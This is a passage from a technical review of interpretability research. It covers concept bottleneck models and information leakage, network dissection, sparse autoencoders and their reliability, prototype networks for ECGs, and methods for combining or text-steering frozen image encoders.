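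The high concept accuracy is also misleading. Koh and colleagues replaced the labels of individual photographs with a majority vote for each species, so every crow counts as black-winged even when its wings are out of view. These votes agree with the annotations of single photographs in only about 82% of cases. A model can score well above 82% only by recognising the species and inferring its usual attributes, but a bottleneck model is supposed to infer the species from the attributes. The knee experiment is better evidence for what bottlenecks can do, because its labels describe individual X-rays.

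To find out where the extra information came from, Saralajew and colleagues limited how much of the photograph each concept score could use. A linear probe on the scores identified 72% of the species with the whole image, 43% with patches 33 pixels wide, and 16% with 9-pixel patches. Part of this drop came from losing useful detail, since concept accuracy also fell, from 95.8% to 90.4% and then 76.2%. But even with 33-pixel patches, the scores for wings, bodies and tails depended mostly on the head, which identifies a species well. They depended on the head much less when the model trained on labels for individual photographs.

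They also blurred the part of the bird that a concept refers to. In a concept embedding model, a variant that stores a vector for each concept as well as a score, this lowered the concept's score by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. A person watching the scores would have seen almost no reason for the change.

*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) compared six recent bottleneck models on three datasets. The table shows the range of their accuracies in per cent.

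| Model type | Birds | PartImageNet | Pascal-Part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three hard models | 72–73 | 9–10 | 52–70 |
| Three soft models | 70–74 | 71–75 | 80–83 |
| Standard network | 73 | 77 | 89 |

PartImageNet has only 40 concepts, all object parts, for 158 classes. A classifier given their true values reaches about 12% accuracy. The soft models reach more than 70%, so most of their accuracy must come from other information. The hard models stayed within the limit set by the concepts and were almost useless for the task. On the birds, bottleneck models now match a standard network, but Saralajew and colleagues explain in their audit why this is weak evidence about how the models use concepts.

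Leakage scores can be too low. Alshami and colleagues measure how much more information each predicted concept gives about the answer than its true value does, then average over concepts. This can miss information that emerges only when a model combines many concept scores. On the bird dataset, a hard model can also appear free of leakage because the majority-vote labels already identify the species. *CBM-Bench* reports almost no leakage in hard models, but when Saralajew and colleagues rounded the scores of the concept embedding model trained on these labels, a probe's accuracy fell only from 69.7% to 69.5%.

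A low score may mean that a model doesn't use its concepts. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one of four designs scored close to zero because it predicted the answer from the image instead.

### The case for allowing some leakage

A model that must make every prediction from named concepts is seriously handicapped when important concepts are missing. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) therefore argues that leakage can be benign. Its main example is a bird model with 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed components. During training, an extra loss penalises wrong predictions when all the named concepts are set to their true values, so the part of the model that makes the final prediction learns to respond correctly when concepts are corrected.

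This model identified 73.3% of the species, compared with 47.6% for an independent model limited to the 22 concepts, and corrections continued to improve its answers. Its concept scores were about as accurate as the independent model's, with an AUROC of 0.937 compared with 0.939. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted components for each species, compared with 4.5 for two training runs of the independent model. Without the additional loss, the overlap with the independent model was only 2.0.

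By the usual measures, the leaky model is as interpretable as the independent one, but those measures mainly cover naming and correction. A person who knows all 22 of the independent model's scores can calculate its answer, even if that answer is often wrong. To calculate the leaky model's answer, they would also need its 500 unnamed components. Espinosa Zarlenga prefers a partial explanation with a much better answer, which is reasonable if people mainly want to give the model hints, but less convincing if they need to check why it gave its answer.

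Later work by a group that includes Espinosa Zarlenga also weakened the claim about correction. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) examined the two conditions proposed for benign leakage: the extra components must hold all the task information that the concepts lack, and the information about each concept must be in the component that a correction changes. The researchers proved that corrections can still do arbitrarily large harm when the second condition holds exactly and the first holds as closely as one likes.

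A user will probably correct only a few concepts, which can make a prediction worse if the errors had been canceling out. Suppose a model scores "red wing" 0 and "hooked beak" 1, when the true values are 1 and 0, and then adds the scores. The total is right, but correcting only the wing raises it to 2, which may change a right answer into a wrong one. Espinosa Zarlenga's additional loss covers only the case in which every concept is correct, and in experiments it did not reliably prevent this harm. Verghese and colleagues add a loss that penalizes each correction that increases the error along the way. Using both losses made the harm much rarer and smaller without reducing accuracy.

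### Matching units to concepts

Nobody names the components of a general-purpose encoder in advance, so researchers have to look for ones that happen to match a concept. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau et al., 2017) automated this search for image networks. For each unit in a convolutional layer, the method marks the image positions where the unit's response is among its strongest 0.5% over a large collection of images. It then compares the marked area with the areas people have labelled for each of 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, parts and objects.

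The score is the overlap between the two areas divided by the total area they cover. If a unit marks 100 pixels, lamps cover 300 and 40 pixels belong to both, the score is 40 / 360, or 0.11. Any unit that scores above 0.04 counts as a detector for its best concept. This is a low threshold, since two areas of equal size reach it with an overlap of about 8%. The interpretability of a layer is the number of different concepts for which it has detectors. Human judges accepted 71% of the labels for the last convolutional layer of one network, compared with 91% of labels written by humans.

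Randomly rotating that layer reduced the number of different detectors by 80%. But after the researchers retrained the later layers, the network recognised scenes about as well with the rotation (51.7%) as without it (51.9%). Accuracy therefore doesn't require easily named units or automatically produce them.

Zhou and colleagues also compared supervised networks with 12 self-supervised ones, trained on tasks such as colouring black-and-white photographs, solving image puzzles or predicting the order of video frames. The self-supervised networks had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. The network trained to colour photographs had almost no colour detectors, probably because its input had no colour. All but one of the 12 used AlexNet or a design derived from it, and their features were much worse for recognising images than those of supervised networks. The shortage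 of object detectors may therefore reflect the weak training tasks of the time more than the absence of labels.

### Are newer encoders easier to read?

The shortage of object detectors has largely disappeared. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) labelled neurons in four vision transformers of the same size by matching the images that most activate each neuron with 20,000 common English words. In the late layers of both DINOv2 and a supervised network, a large share of the labelled neurons responded to animals, plants and other natural things. The number of object neurons in DINOv2 also rose sharply in its last layer. MAE still leaned towards textures and had the fewest distinct concepts, while the supervised network had the most. Fine-tuning for birds or blood cells generally reduced the number of concepts, so making an encoder more task-specific can narrow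 the range of concepts people can find in it.

Labeling a component automatically doesn't show that people understand it. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested people's understanding with 377 participants. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so they first used sparse autoencoders to extract cleaner features. Participants saw images that activated a feature strongly, with the active areas marked. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new image, and others described it in words. The table compares four general-purpose encoders with a supervised network of similar size, using median scores for the first three rows.

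| Measure | Supervised | CLIP | DINOv3 | SigLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating the feature (chance = 50) | 86.0 | 79.7 | 79.6 | 71.4 | 71.0 |
| Match of description and images (chance = 0.19) | 0.273 | 0.266 | 0.260 | 0.253 | 0.259 |
| Agreement between descriptions | 0.519 | 0.440 | 0.458 | 0.443 | 0.433 |
| Participants' confidence (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.51 | 3.41 | 3.38 | 3.68 |

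Participants were best at locating and describing the supervised network's features. They were most confident about DINOv2's, even though they located those least accurately. Accuracy on downstream tasks didn't explain the differences between encoders. Features were easier to understand if they responded to small areas of the image and if the encoder grouped things into broad categories as people do.

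Colin and colleagues may have favoured the supervised network in how they selected features. They chose the features that mattered most for classifying ImageNet pictures, the kind of task supervised training prepares a network for. Features for depth or texture, which a general-purpose encoder may need for other tasks, were less likely to be selected. The explanations for the differences are also tentative because the study included only six models, including a smaller supervised one.

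Other measurements give mixed results. In *Language Model as Visual Explainer* (2024), explanations based on visual attributes were more accurate for a self-supervised DINO network than for its supervised counterpart. Older human studies, in which participants chose which of two images would activate a unit, are harder to compare because how often people choose correctly without useful examples varies between networks. When Colin and colleagues repeated this test with uninformative examples, participants still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for one network and 53.6% for another. Adjusting for this difference reversed the two networks' ranking. Current evidence therefore suggests a moderate disadvantage for general-purpose encoders, at least for features that matter in ordinary image classification.

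### Prototypes learned without labels

Tying a component to an example can also make it readable. A prototype network compares a new case with stored pieces of training cases and bases its prediction on the similarities. A doctor, for example, can see which earlier heart recording a new one resembles. These networks usually learn their prototypes from the labels of a single task, so a new task requires new prototypes.

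Song, Sethi and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoSSL*, separate finding the patterns from giving them labels. Their method works as follows for electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity:

1. An encoder and 1,000 prototypes learn together from unlabelled ECGs. The encoder describes each recording by its similarities to the prototypes. Contrastive training makes these descriptions alike for two recordings of the same patient and different for recordings of different patients.
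2. For a new task, the method compares how strongly each prototype responds to recordings with and without a given diagnosis, and divides the difference by the typical spread. It then assigns 14 prototypes to every diagnosis so that the total of these scores is as high as possible.
3. It replaces each assigned prototype with the most similar piece of a real training recording that has the diagnosis.
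4. A logistic regression, which is a simple linear classifier, predicts the diagnosis from the similarities to these pieces.

The researchers tested ProtoSSL on six ECG datasets against prototype networks trained with labels. The table shows the AUROC, averaged over the labels in each dataset.

| Dataset | Trained with this dataset's labels | Pretrained with other labels, frozen | ProtoSSL, frozen | ProtoSSL, fine-tuned |
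|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoNext | 0.805 | 0.763 | 0.810 | 0.819 |
| MIMIC-IV-ECG | 0.805 | 0.774 | 0.806 | 0.813 |
| ZZU pECG (children) | 0.790 | 0.696 | 0.776 | 0.815 |
| PTB-XL | 0.900 | 0.836 | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| CinC Georgia | 0.862 | 0.831 | 0.845 | 0.883 |
| CODE-15% | 0.962 | 0.948 | 0.949 | 0.966 |

Frozen ProtoSSL came close to networks trained fully on each task, and fine-tuning put it ahead on all six ECG datasets. Prototypes learned from the labels of another dataset transferred less well, especially to three datasets whose labels had not appeared in pretraining. Results on audio were more mixed. On recordings of emotional speech, even fine-tuned ProtoSSL reached only 59.1% accuracy, compared with 60.6% for a network trained directly on the task. On four of the six ECG datasets, frozen ProtoSSL also did worse than an encoder with the same pretraining but no prototype layer. On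 EchoNext, raising the number of prototypes per label from 14 to 83 closed this gap when there were at least 8,000 training examples.

Seven final-year medical students then judged the explanations for 20 PTB-XL recordings without knowing which model had produced them. They rated 91.4% of the frozen ProtoSSL prototypes as good examples of the diagnosis, compared with 66.4% for the network trained on PTB-XL labels. They also accepted 82.9% of ProtoSSL's matches between a prototype and a new recording, compared with 67.9% for the other network. The reported p-value of 0.0156 is the lowest this test can give with seven people, so every student must have rated ProtoSSL higher on both measures.

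The study included only recordings that both models had classified correctly, so it doesn't show whether the explanations would help a doctor notice a mistake. The students didn't predict the model's output or try to correct it, and they didn't rate the fine-tuned version, which was the most accurate.

### Do readable components need labels during training?

Labels can be added after the encoder has been trained. When Song and colleagues assigned prototypes separately on three ECG datasets, their method chose the same prototypes for the same diagnosis far more often than chance would predict, so the encoder had evidently learned these patterns before anyone supplied a diagnosis. But a label such as "right bundle branch block" only identifies the condition that the stored example illustrates, not which part of the curve matters, whereas "bone spurs" in the knee model names a specific piece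 of evidence.

Koh and colleagues concluded that training with the concepts from the start is better, because their linear probes made almost three times as many errors on bird concepts as their bottleneck models. But they probed a network trained only to identify species, and used majority votes as the concept labels. The result does not show how well the same concepts could be recovered from a self-supervised encoder that keeps more of the information in the image.

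Correction has so far depended more on concept labels. Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary network without a concept-prediction task, but replaced 22 of its components with true concept values during part of the training. People could then correct its answers through those components, which came to match the concepts with an average AUROC of 0.81, well below the 0.94 of models trained to predict the concepts. The method still required concept labels. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tested a bottleneck that gets its concepts without human labels. Giving it the true values of all its concepts sharply reduced its accuracy, while the same correction improved the three other models tested. The rest of the model had learned to use the named components for something other than those concepts.

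## Can readable concepts be recovered from a general-purpose representation?

Researchers can look for readable concepts in a trained encoder by choosing a concept, labeling examples of it, and fitting a probe to the frozen features. Without choosing a concept first, they can also train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns without labels to represent each feature vector using a few entries from a large dictionary. They then try to name each entry by looking at the inputs that activate it.

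### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let x be a feature vector with D components and z a list of activations for M dictionary entries, where M is usually much larger than D. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give a common form:

z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)),

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The first line scores every entry, keeps the K highest scores and sets the others to zero, along with any negative ones. The second line rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of the columns of W_dec, each of which is the direction belonging to one entry. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖x̂ − x‖². Another version omits the TopK step and minimises

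‖x̂ − x‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute activations. A larger λ leaves fewer entries active.

Networks can store more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition, so a dictionary can usefully have more entries than the vector has components. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) discuss the smallest case, two features in one dimension, in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Suppose the network stores h = f₁ − f₂, where neither feature is ever negative and both are usually zero. Then f₁ is almost always active when h is positive, and f₂ when h is negative, so ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h) recover both features. But a linear probe on h can explain at most half the variance of either feature, because half the variation in h comes from the other one.

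There are too many entries to name by hand, so researchers usually use a language model. Given texts that activate an entry strongly and texts that don't, the model generates a description of what the first group has in common. To check the description, a language model marks which texts in a new set fit it, and the researchers compare these marks with the entry's activations.

Probing is task-specific, while dictionary learning is task-agnostic. A probe learns one target from labels, so each new target needs new labels and a new probe. A dictionary is learned without a target, and people can search it for any concept, whereas a concept bottleneck model needs its list of concepts before training. But the dictionary's training objective also favours some information, namely concepts that account for more of the variation in the features. Leaving out a concept that accounts for little of it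 adds little to the reconstruction error, so that concept may get no entry of its own, however much it matters to the user.

### Dictionaries against probes on 113 text tasks

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether dictionary entries are a better input for a probe than the original features. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline appeared on a front page. The features came from one layer of the language model Gemma-2-9B, at the last token (a word or part of one) of each text.

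For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 entries whose average activation differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared this with five ordinary methods applied to the original features, including logistic regression, nearest neighbours and small neural networks.

To imitate a practitioner, the researchers chose the method with the best validation score for each task and then measured its AUROC on test data. They did this once with only the ordinary methods and once with autoencoder probes added. With plenty of balanced data, an autoencoder probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding the probes slightly lowered the average test AUROC.

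The autoencoder probes brought no meaningful average gain when the researchers cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, or flipped up to half of the labels. Readable entries should have helped most with such poor data, because they narrow down what the probe can learn. The autoencoder probes also often did worse than logistic regression on eight datasets whose test texts differed from the training texts.

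One of those failures also shows how a name can mislead. A language model had described one entry as detecting "mentions of living rooms". The entry separated English sentences with and without the phrase almost perfectly (AUROC 0.99), but the AUROC was only 0.64 on French translations because the entry does not respond to the French phrase at all. It detects something closer to an English expression than to the idea of a living room.

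The results also depended on the strength of the competing probes. Autoencoder probes won on 2.2% of datasets when they used only the last token, and on 19.6% when they could use each entry's highest activation anywhere in the text. That second figure fell to 8.7% after the researchers added an ordinary probe that learns which tokens to attend to. Their own early results had also favoured autoencoders before they improved the baselines.

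Kantamneni and colleagues don't conclude from this that sparse autoencoders fail in general. Even a dictionary of the model's true features might help a probe only slightly. If logistic regression can already read a concept from the original features, the concept is explicit for a linear decoder, and rewriting the features can add little usable information.

### Finding concepts nobody has named

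Peng and colleagues accept these results but argue that they concern only tasks in which a person specifies the concept in advance. These tasks include concept detection and steering, which means changing a model's internal features to bring a chosen concept into its output. Peng and colleagues cite a second large evaluation, covering 500 concepts, in which simple baselines beat autoencoders at detection, and prompting and fine-tuning beat them at steering. They believe that dictionaries are most useful for discovering concepts that no one has specified.

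Their main example is a method for finding what makes people click on headlines. It trains a sparse autoencoder on numerical representations of the headlines, selects the autoencoder's features that predict clicks, and has a language model name them. The names serve as hypotheses, such as "headlines about protests get more clicks". The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or direct prompting, and human raters found them more helpful.

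Researchers used methods closely related to sparse autoencoders to study how a language model writes rhymes and adds numbers. After writing "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model had to add a rhyming line. An entry for "rabbit" was already active at the end of the first line, so the model had planned the rhyme before starting the second. When the model added 36 and 59, one active entry stood for a result ending in 5 and another for adding roughly 40 and 50. Dictionaries have also helped researchers find that human raters in one preference dataset often favoured toxic answers, and suggest which protein features predict stability in heat.

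Peng and colleagues attribute the poor results on known concepts partly to the information that an autoencoder loses. This loss can't fully explain the results, because an encoder can lose information and still make the rest easier to use. Their stronger argument is that an unreliable dictionary entry directly harms a detector, but in a search for hypotheses an entry only has to suggest an idea. Once the idea has a name, people can label new data for it and test it without the dictionary. These tests can eliminate false discoveries but can't reveal concepts that the dictionary missed.

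Kantamneni and colleagues also used dictionaries for discovery and found that simpler methods sometimes worked as well. One dictionary entry led them to suspect errors in a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and a majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of its labels. Another entry, which responded mostly to punctuation, revealed that the AI-written texts in a second dataset ended in a full stop more often than the human ones. Logistic regression also exposed both problems. But it provides only one direction per task, whereas a dictionary can separate several influences, so dictionaries are easier to justify when the answer may have many parts.

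The division into known and unknown concepts sorts published results and does not come from an experiment designed to test it. One of the lead authors who proposed it also led the headline study. Peng and colleagues themselves expect autoencoders to improve at handling known concepts. In vision, *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) already reports more favourable results, including steering an image generator through its text encoder.

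### What a dictionary finds in DINOv2

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied the method to DINOv2, a self-supervised image encoder, in *Into the Rabbit Hull*. The version they studied turns an image into 261 vectors of 768 numbers each. Of these vectors, 256 each describe one patch of the image, one summarises the whole image for classification, and four, called registers, are not tied to a fixed place in it.

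Their dictionary has 32,000 entries, about eight of which are active for each vector. To make repeated training runs agree better, they required every entry to be a weighted average of real feature vectors, with no negative weights. In practice, they formed these averages from 128,000 typical vectors computed from 1.4 million images. The dictionary reproduced more than 88% of the variance in DINOv2's features.

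They then asked which entries three tasks rely on. Since x is approximately the sum of the active directions dᵢ multiplied by their activations zᵢ, the average contribution of entry i to the output of a linear probe with weights w is

E[zᵢ]·(w·dᵢ).

If an entry has an average activation of 0.1 and its direction has a dot product of 5 with the weights for "rabbit", it adds 0.5 to the average rabbit score.

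Classification, segmentation and depth estimation used largely different parts of the dictionary. Classification drew on the widest range, perhaps because it has the most possible outputs. For several classes, the most important entries included "Elsewhere" concepts as well as objects and their parts. In a picture of a rabbit, such an entry is active almost everywhere except on the rabbit, but it becomes inactive if the rabbit is removed. A heat map of its activations would wrongly suggest that the classifier relies on the background.

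For segmentation, the 50 most important entries all responded to outlines and borders, and their directions were similar. For depth, the researchers altered images to remove particular cues and found three main groups of entries. One responded to perspective cues such as converging lines, another to shadows and gradual changes in light, and the third to sudden changes in texture. Hundreds of other entries were active only in the registers and seemed to describe the whole image, including its lighting, motion blur or artistic style.

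DINOv2 was trained without labels for depth or borders, so these results are good evidence that a task-agnostic encoder can contain recognisable parts suited to different tasks. But the scores don't cover the share of DINOv2's features that the dictionary fails to reproduce, and the researchers chose many of the names by inspecting images themselves.

### Are concepts single directions?

A sparse autoencoder gives every concept one direction and assumes that only a few concepts are active at once. Fel and colleagues test a version of this idea in which the directions should also be nearly perpendicular. DINOv2 only partly fits these assumptions. Three directions, for the left, right and bottom of the image, were active across the whole dataset. Others were almost opposite to each other and represented opposite concepts, such as white and black shirts. The directions were also more alike than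 random ones, and training made them more alike.

Fel and colleagues therefore suggest that a feature vector is a sum of several mixtures, each a weighted average of a few typical points, or archetypes. The vector for a patch of a rabbit might combine a point near "rabbit" among animals, one near "brown" among colours, and one near "fluffy" among textures. A concept would then be a region around an archetype, not a direction that extends indefinitely. If so, pushing a feature far enough along a "rabbit" direction would eventually move it away from anything the encoder produces for real images.

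Fel and colleagues call this the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis, after the Minkowski sum, a way of adding shapes together. The transformer's design gives this some support, because each attention head computes a weighted average of vectors and the layer adds up the results from all heads. In experiments, ten archetypes per image reproduced its patch vectors at least as accurately as the sparse autoencoder. This comparison favours the archetypes, because they could be fitted to each image separately, while the autoencoder's dictionary had to serve all images. Fel and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and point out that other structures could produce the same patterns.

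### Different dictionaries from the same features

Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data with the same settings can learn substantially different dictionaries if their random starting values differ. If one run yields an entry for beer bottles and the next doesn't, it is unclear whether the concept comes from the encoder or from that particular run.

The concepts recovered also depend on the autoencoder's design. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) trained five kinds of autoencoder on images of handwritten digits. One that used only ReLU to make activations sparse learned dictionary entries resembling whole digits, while the others mostly learned pen strokes. Both are reasonable ways to describe a digit, and the data alone don't favour either.

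Costa and colleagues trace part of the problem to the encoder, which calculates all activations in one pass. Suppose the directions for "dog" and "golden retriever" have length one and a cosine of 0.8, and the input is exactly the "dog" direction. Scoring each direction by its dot product with the input gives 1 for "dog" and 0.8 for "golden retriever", so both seem active. Their alternative, matching pursuit, selects the highest-scoring direction, subtracts its contribution and scores what is left. In this example, nothing is left after subtracting "dog", so "golden retriever" stays at zero.

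Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, also replace the one-pass encoder. For each input, they search for the non-negative activations a that minimise

½‖x − W_dec a − b_dec‖² + λ‖a‖₁.

The penalty makes the activations too small, so a second step adjusts the active ones without the penalty. An additional loss keeps entries that are active together from becoming nearly identical.

To see why one pass isn't enough, they built artificial features from a known dictionary and trained ordinary autoencoders on them. The table shows results for the ReLU autoencoders. The second column gives the average cosine between learned and true directions, and the last two give the correlation between estimated and true activations.

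| True entries | Directions | Activations, one pass | Activations, recalculated for each input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.983 | 0.833 | 0.975 |
| 6,144 | 0.970 | 0.780 | 0.962 |
| 9,216 | 0.777 | 0.555 | 0.672 |
| 12,288 | 0.367 | 0.157 | 0.168 |

With the smaller dictionaries, the autoencoder found the right directions but estimated their activations poorly, and recalculating the activations corrected most of the error. With the largest, the directions were wrong, so better activations hardly helped. The new method, which uses the search throughout training, recovered directions and activations almost perfectly in all 16 artificial settings.

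On real features from DINOv2, CLIP and two small language models, matched entries from different runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.84, and their activations had a correlation of 0.78. These figures were 17.6% and 35.9% higher than the averages for six kinds of autoencoder, and 1.9% and 13.3% higher than the best competitor on each measure.

More consistent entries were not clearly better at detecting known concepts. On the 113 text tasks, probes using five entries reached an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.79, compared with 0.80 for the best autoencoders. The results also don't show how finely to divide a concept. A small dictionary for CLIP had one entry for golden retrievers, while one four times as large had six, for features such as fur, tails and muzzles. Choi and colleagues tested only fairly small models, and their method takes more computation than an ordinary autoencoder.

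### Random and untrained dictionaries

Researchers also compare trained dictionaries with random ones, because separate runs can agree on a dictionary that describes the encoder incorrectly. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) froze parts of the autoencoder at their random starting values. In probes that used the five best entries, the frozen versions scored only 3–8% below fully trained ones. Another version matched, and sometimes beat, trained ReLU autoencoders on reconstruction quality, even though its directions could move only slightly from their random starting values.

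With thousands of random directions to choose from, a few will probably separate the examples of almost any concept by chance. The result shows that good scores on these tests are weak evidence that a trained dictionary's entries match the encoder's own features, though it doesn't show that training a dictionary is pointless.

Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, dispense with training the dictionary altogether. They record only whether each component of a language model's feature vector is positive or negative. If p is the share of a concept's words for which a component is positive, and q the share among all other words, the component's score is

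(1 + |p − q|) / 2.

Components that score at least 0.75 form the concept's pattern. A component that is positive for 90% of animal words and 40% of other words just meets this threshold. The more a new word's signs agree with the pattern, the better the word matches the concept.

With 50 example words per concept, this method detected nearly all of 175 named concepts in four language models, with average AUROCs above 0.99. Those scores are for isolated words and seem to include the words used to define each pattern. In running text, the average AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.96.

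The method can also work without labels, by grouping words with similar signs. For example, the neighbours of "France" split into names for its capital and names of other countries. The grouping produced between 37,327 and 682,323 "concepts", depending on the model and the layer. Such a wide range suggests that the number depends on the procedure as well as the model.

The same study compared DINOv2 with a supervised vision transformer of the same design. Sign patterns detected 9 of 12 broad ImageNet categories in DINOv2 (AUROC 0.831) and 11 of 12 in the supervised network (AUROC 0.977). The supervised network had trained on ImageNet labels, so this test favoured it, as did the human study of dictionary features by Colin and colleagues.

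### When can unlabelled data determine the concepts?

In *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, Squires and Ravikumar (2026) treat concepts as hidden causes of the features. A concept is identifiable if only one account of it fits the distribution of the features, apart from harmless changes such as renaming. In one example, a network has just two states, u and v, which occur equally often.

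| | First explanation | Second explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden concepts | c and d, each half of the time | a three quarters of the time, b one quarter |
| How they produce the states | c always gives u, d always gives v | a gives u two times in three, otherwise v; b always gives v |
| Resulting states | u and v, half each | u and v, half each |
| Meaning of v | certainly d | a or b, equally likely |

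The two explanations interpret v differently, but no amount of data on u and v can show which is correct. A probe trained with labels for d would not have this problem, because the labels specify which concept to find.

Recovering concepts without labels requires assumptions. Suppose the features are x = Gc, where the concepts c are independent standard normal variables, so the features have covariance GGᵀ. Replacing G with GR, where R is a rotation, leaves the covariance unchanged because GRRᵀGᵀ = GGᵀ. Every rotated set of concepts therefore explains the data equally well.

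Sparsity can remove this ambiguity. If two concepts are rarely active together, most feature vectors lie along one of two lines. A rotated set of concepts would need both components to describe a point on either line. The two lines therefore reveal the concepts, provided that concepts are sparse and combine linearly.

Squires and Ravikumar turn this reasoning into a test for a broad class of models. The test compares all the recombinations of the concepts allowed by the assumptions about how the concepts vary with all those allowed by the assumptions about how the concepts produce features. The concepts are identifiable if only harmless recombinations are in both sets.

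Shi and colleagues review methods that provably recover the true features under explicit assumptions. They also review results showing that minimising reconstruction error does not guarantee recovery. In one analysis, the best possible autoencoder found the true features only when they were extremely sparse. A guarantee applies to a real encoder only if its features at least approximately meet the assumptions, and giving an entry a recognisable name doesn't show that they do.

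If the Minkowski hypothesis is right, DINOv2's features pose a further problem, because different sets of shapes can add up to the same shape. A regular hexagon, for instance, is the sum of two triangles pointing in opposite directions, but also of three line segments, so someone who sees only the hexagon can't tell which shapes produced it. Fel and colleagues therefore recommend also using the attention weights and the features of earlier layers, which contain information about how the encoder built the sum.

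## Can a general-purpose representation be made specific at the time of use?

A general-purpose encoder captures far more information than any one task needs, so users need more labelled examples and the features are hard to interpret. Several methods therefore train an encoder broadly and specialise it only once the task is known. They range from selecting among the outputs of frozen encoders to full fine-tuning, which can change every weight.

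### Combining frozen encoders

Joining the features of several encoders already helped with conflicting invariances and in robot control. Ramtoula, Lajoie and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Features and Where to Find Them*, propose a method called ComBo that learns which parts of several frozen encoders a task needs. They used four vision transformers of the same size: DINOv2, SAM, which learned to outline objects, and SigLIP and DFN CLIP, which learned from captions. ComBo works as follows:

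1. It runs each image through all four encoders and records the output of each of their 12 blocks.
2. It aligns these outputs on one grid and joins all the numbers that belong to the same position, which gives 4 × 12 × 768 = 36,864 numbers per position.
3. A learned linear map compresses them to 128 numbers.
4. A small transformer with 1.7 million parameters predicts the answer from the compressed grid.

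Only the last two steps involve training. ComBo can also estimate which encoders matter. During a preliminary training run, a penalty shrinks the weights that step 3 gives to each encoder, and ComBo treats the encoders that keep the largest weights as the most relevant.

The researchers tested ComBo on 19 classification tasks with 1,000 labelled images each. Natural tasks use ordinary photographs, specialised tasks use medical or satellite images, and structured tasks involve counting objects or estimating distances and angles. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

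| Features | Natural | Specialised | Structured | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | 55.2 | 79.4 | 56.9 | 63.8 |
| DFN CLIP | 79.3 | 85.8 | 61.6 | 75.6 |
| SigLIP | 80.5 | 85.4 | 62.6 | 76.2 |
| DINOv2 | 82.6 | 85.9 | 65.0 | 77.9 |
| All four | 83.3 | 86.5 | 64.8 | 78.2 |
| Best two for each task, by estimated relevance | 84.0 | 86.3 | 65.3 | 78.6 |
| DINOv2 with small trained additions | 85.2 | 87.1 | 67.4 | 79.9 |

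Using all four encoders improved on DINOv2 alone by only 0.3 points, and choosing two per task did so by 0.7. Training small additional layers inside DINOv2 worked better than either.

Access to earlier layers mattered much more than additional encoders. In a separate test with a single supervised transformer, ComBo reached 76.5% with the outputs of all blocks and 63.6% with only the last. After the researchers tuned that transformer for each task, the last block alone gave 76.9%. Tuning therefore seems to bring a task's information into the last layer, while ComBo collects it from the layers that already contain it.

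Training ComBo with four encoders took 3.2 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with 13.2 for training small additions in all four. But every prediction requires running all the selected encoders. The encoders stay as general as they were, because training doesn't change them. The result is hardly easier to interpret, since the relevance scores show which encoder a task draws on but not which properties of the image, and the 128 compressed numbers are unlabeled.

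### Steering an image encoder with text

A frozen encoder gives a picture the same vector whatever the user is looking for. For a picture of a cat in front of a bookshelf, DINOv2's summary vector mostly describes the cat. *Steerable Visual Representations* (Ruthardt, Gaur and colleagues, 2026) presents SteerViT, which lets a request such as "bookshelf" change what the encoder computes.

A frozen language encoder first turns the request into a list of vectors. SteerViT then adds a new layer to every other block of the frozen vision transformer, six in all. Each new layer compares every image patch with the words of the request and computes a weighted average of the word vectors for that patch. It adds this average to the patch's own vector:

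new patch vector = old patch vector + tanh(α) · text average.

Each layer learns its own scalar gate, α, which starts at zero, so before training the network computes exactly what DINOv2 does. Training changes only about 21 million added parameters and teaches the network to mark the patches that belong to a described object. This takes 2.28 million pairs of images and descriptions, so SteerViT needs human labels, but only once, not for every later task.

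To measure steerability, the researchers used an image generator to add small objects to photographs of six kinds of scene. The kitchen set, for example, has 500 pictures, of which 100 contain a fruit bowl. Given one of these, the system must find another picture with a fruit bowl among 495 candidates, where chance accuracy is 20%. The system encodes every picture with the same request, which names either the right object or, as a check, a wrong one. The table shows average accuracy across the scenes, in per cent.

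| Encoder | Right object named | Wrong object named |
|---|---|---|
| MAE (no text) | 21.8 | – |
| DINOv2 (no text) | 43.7 | – |
| SigLIP | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| CLIP | 44.2 | 44.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B (multimodal language model) | 64.9 | 41.3 |
| InternVL3-2B (multimodal language model) | 76.0 | 52.3 |
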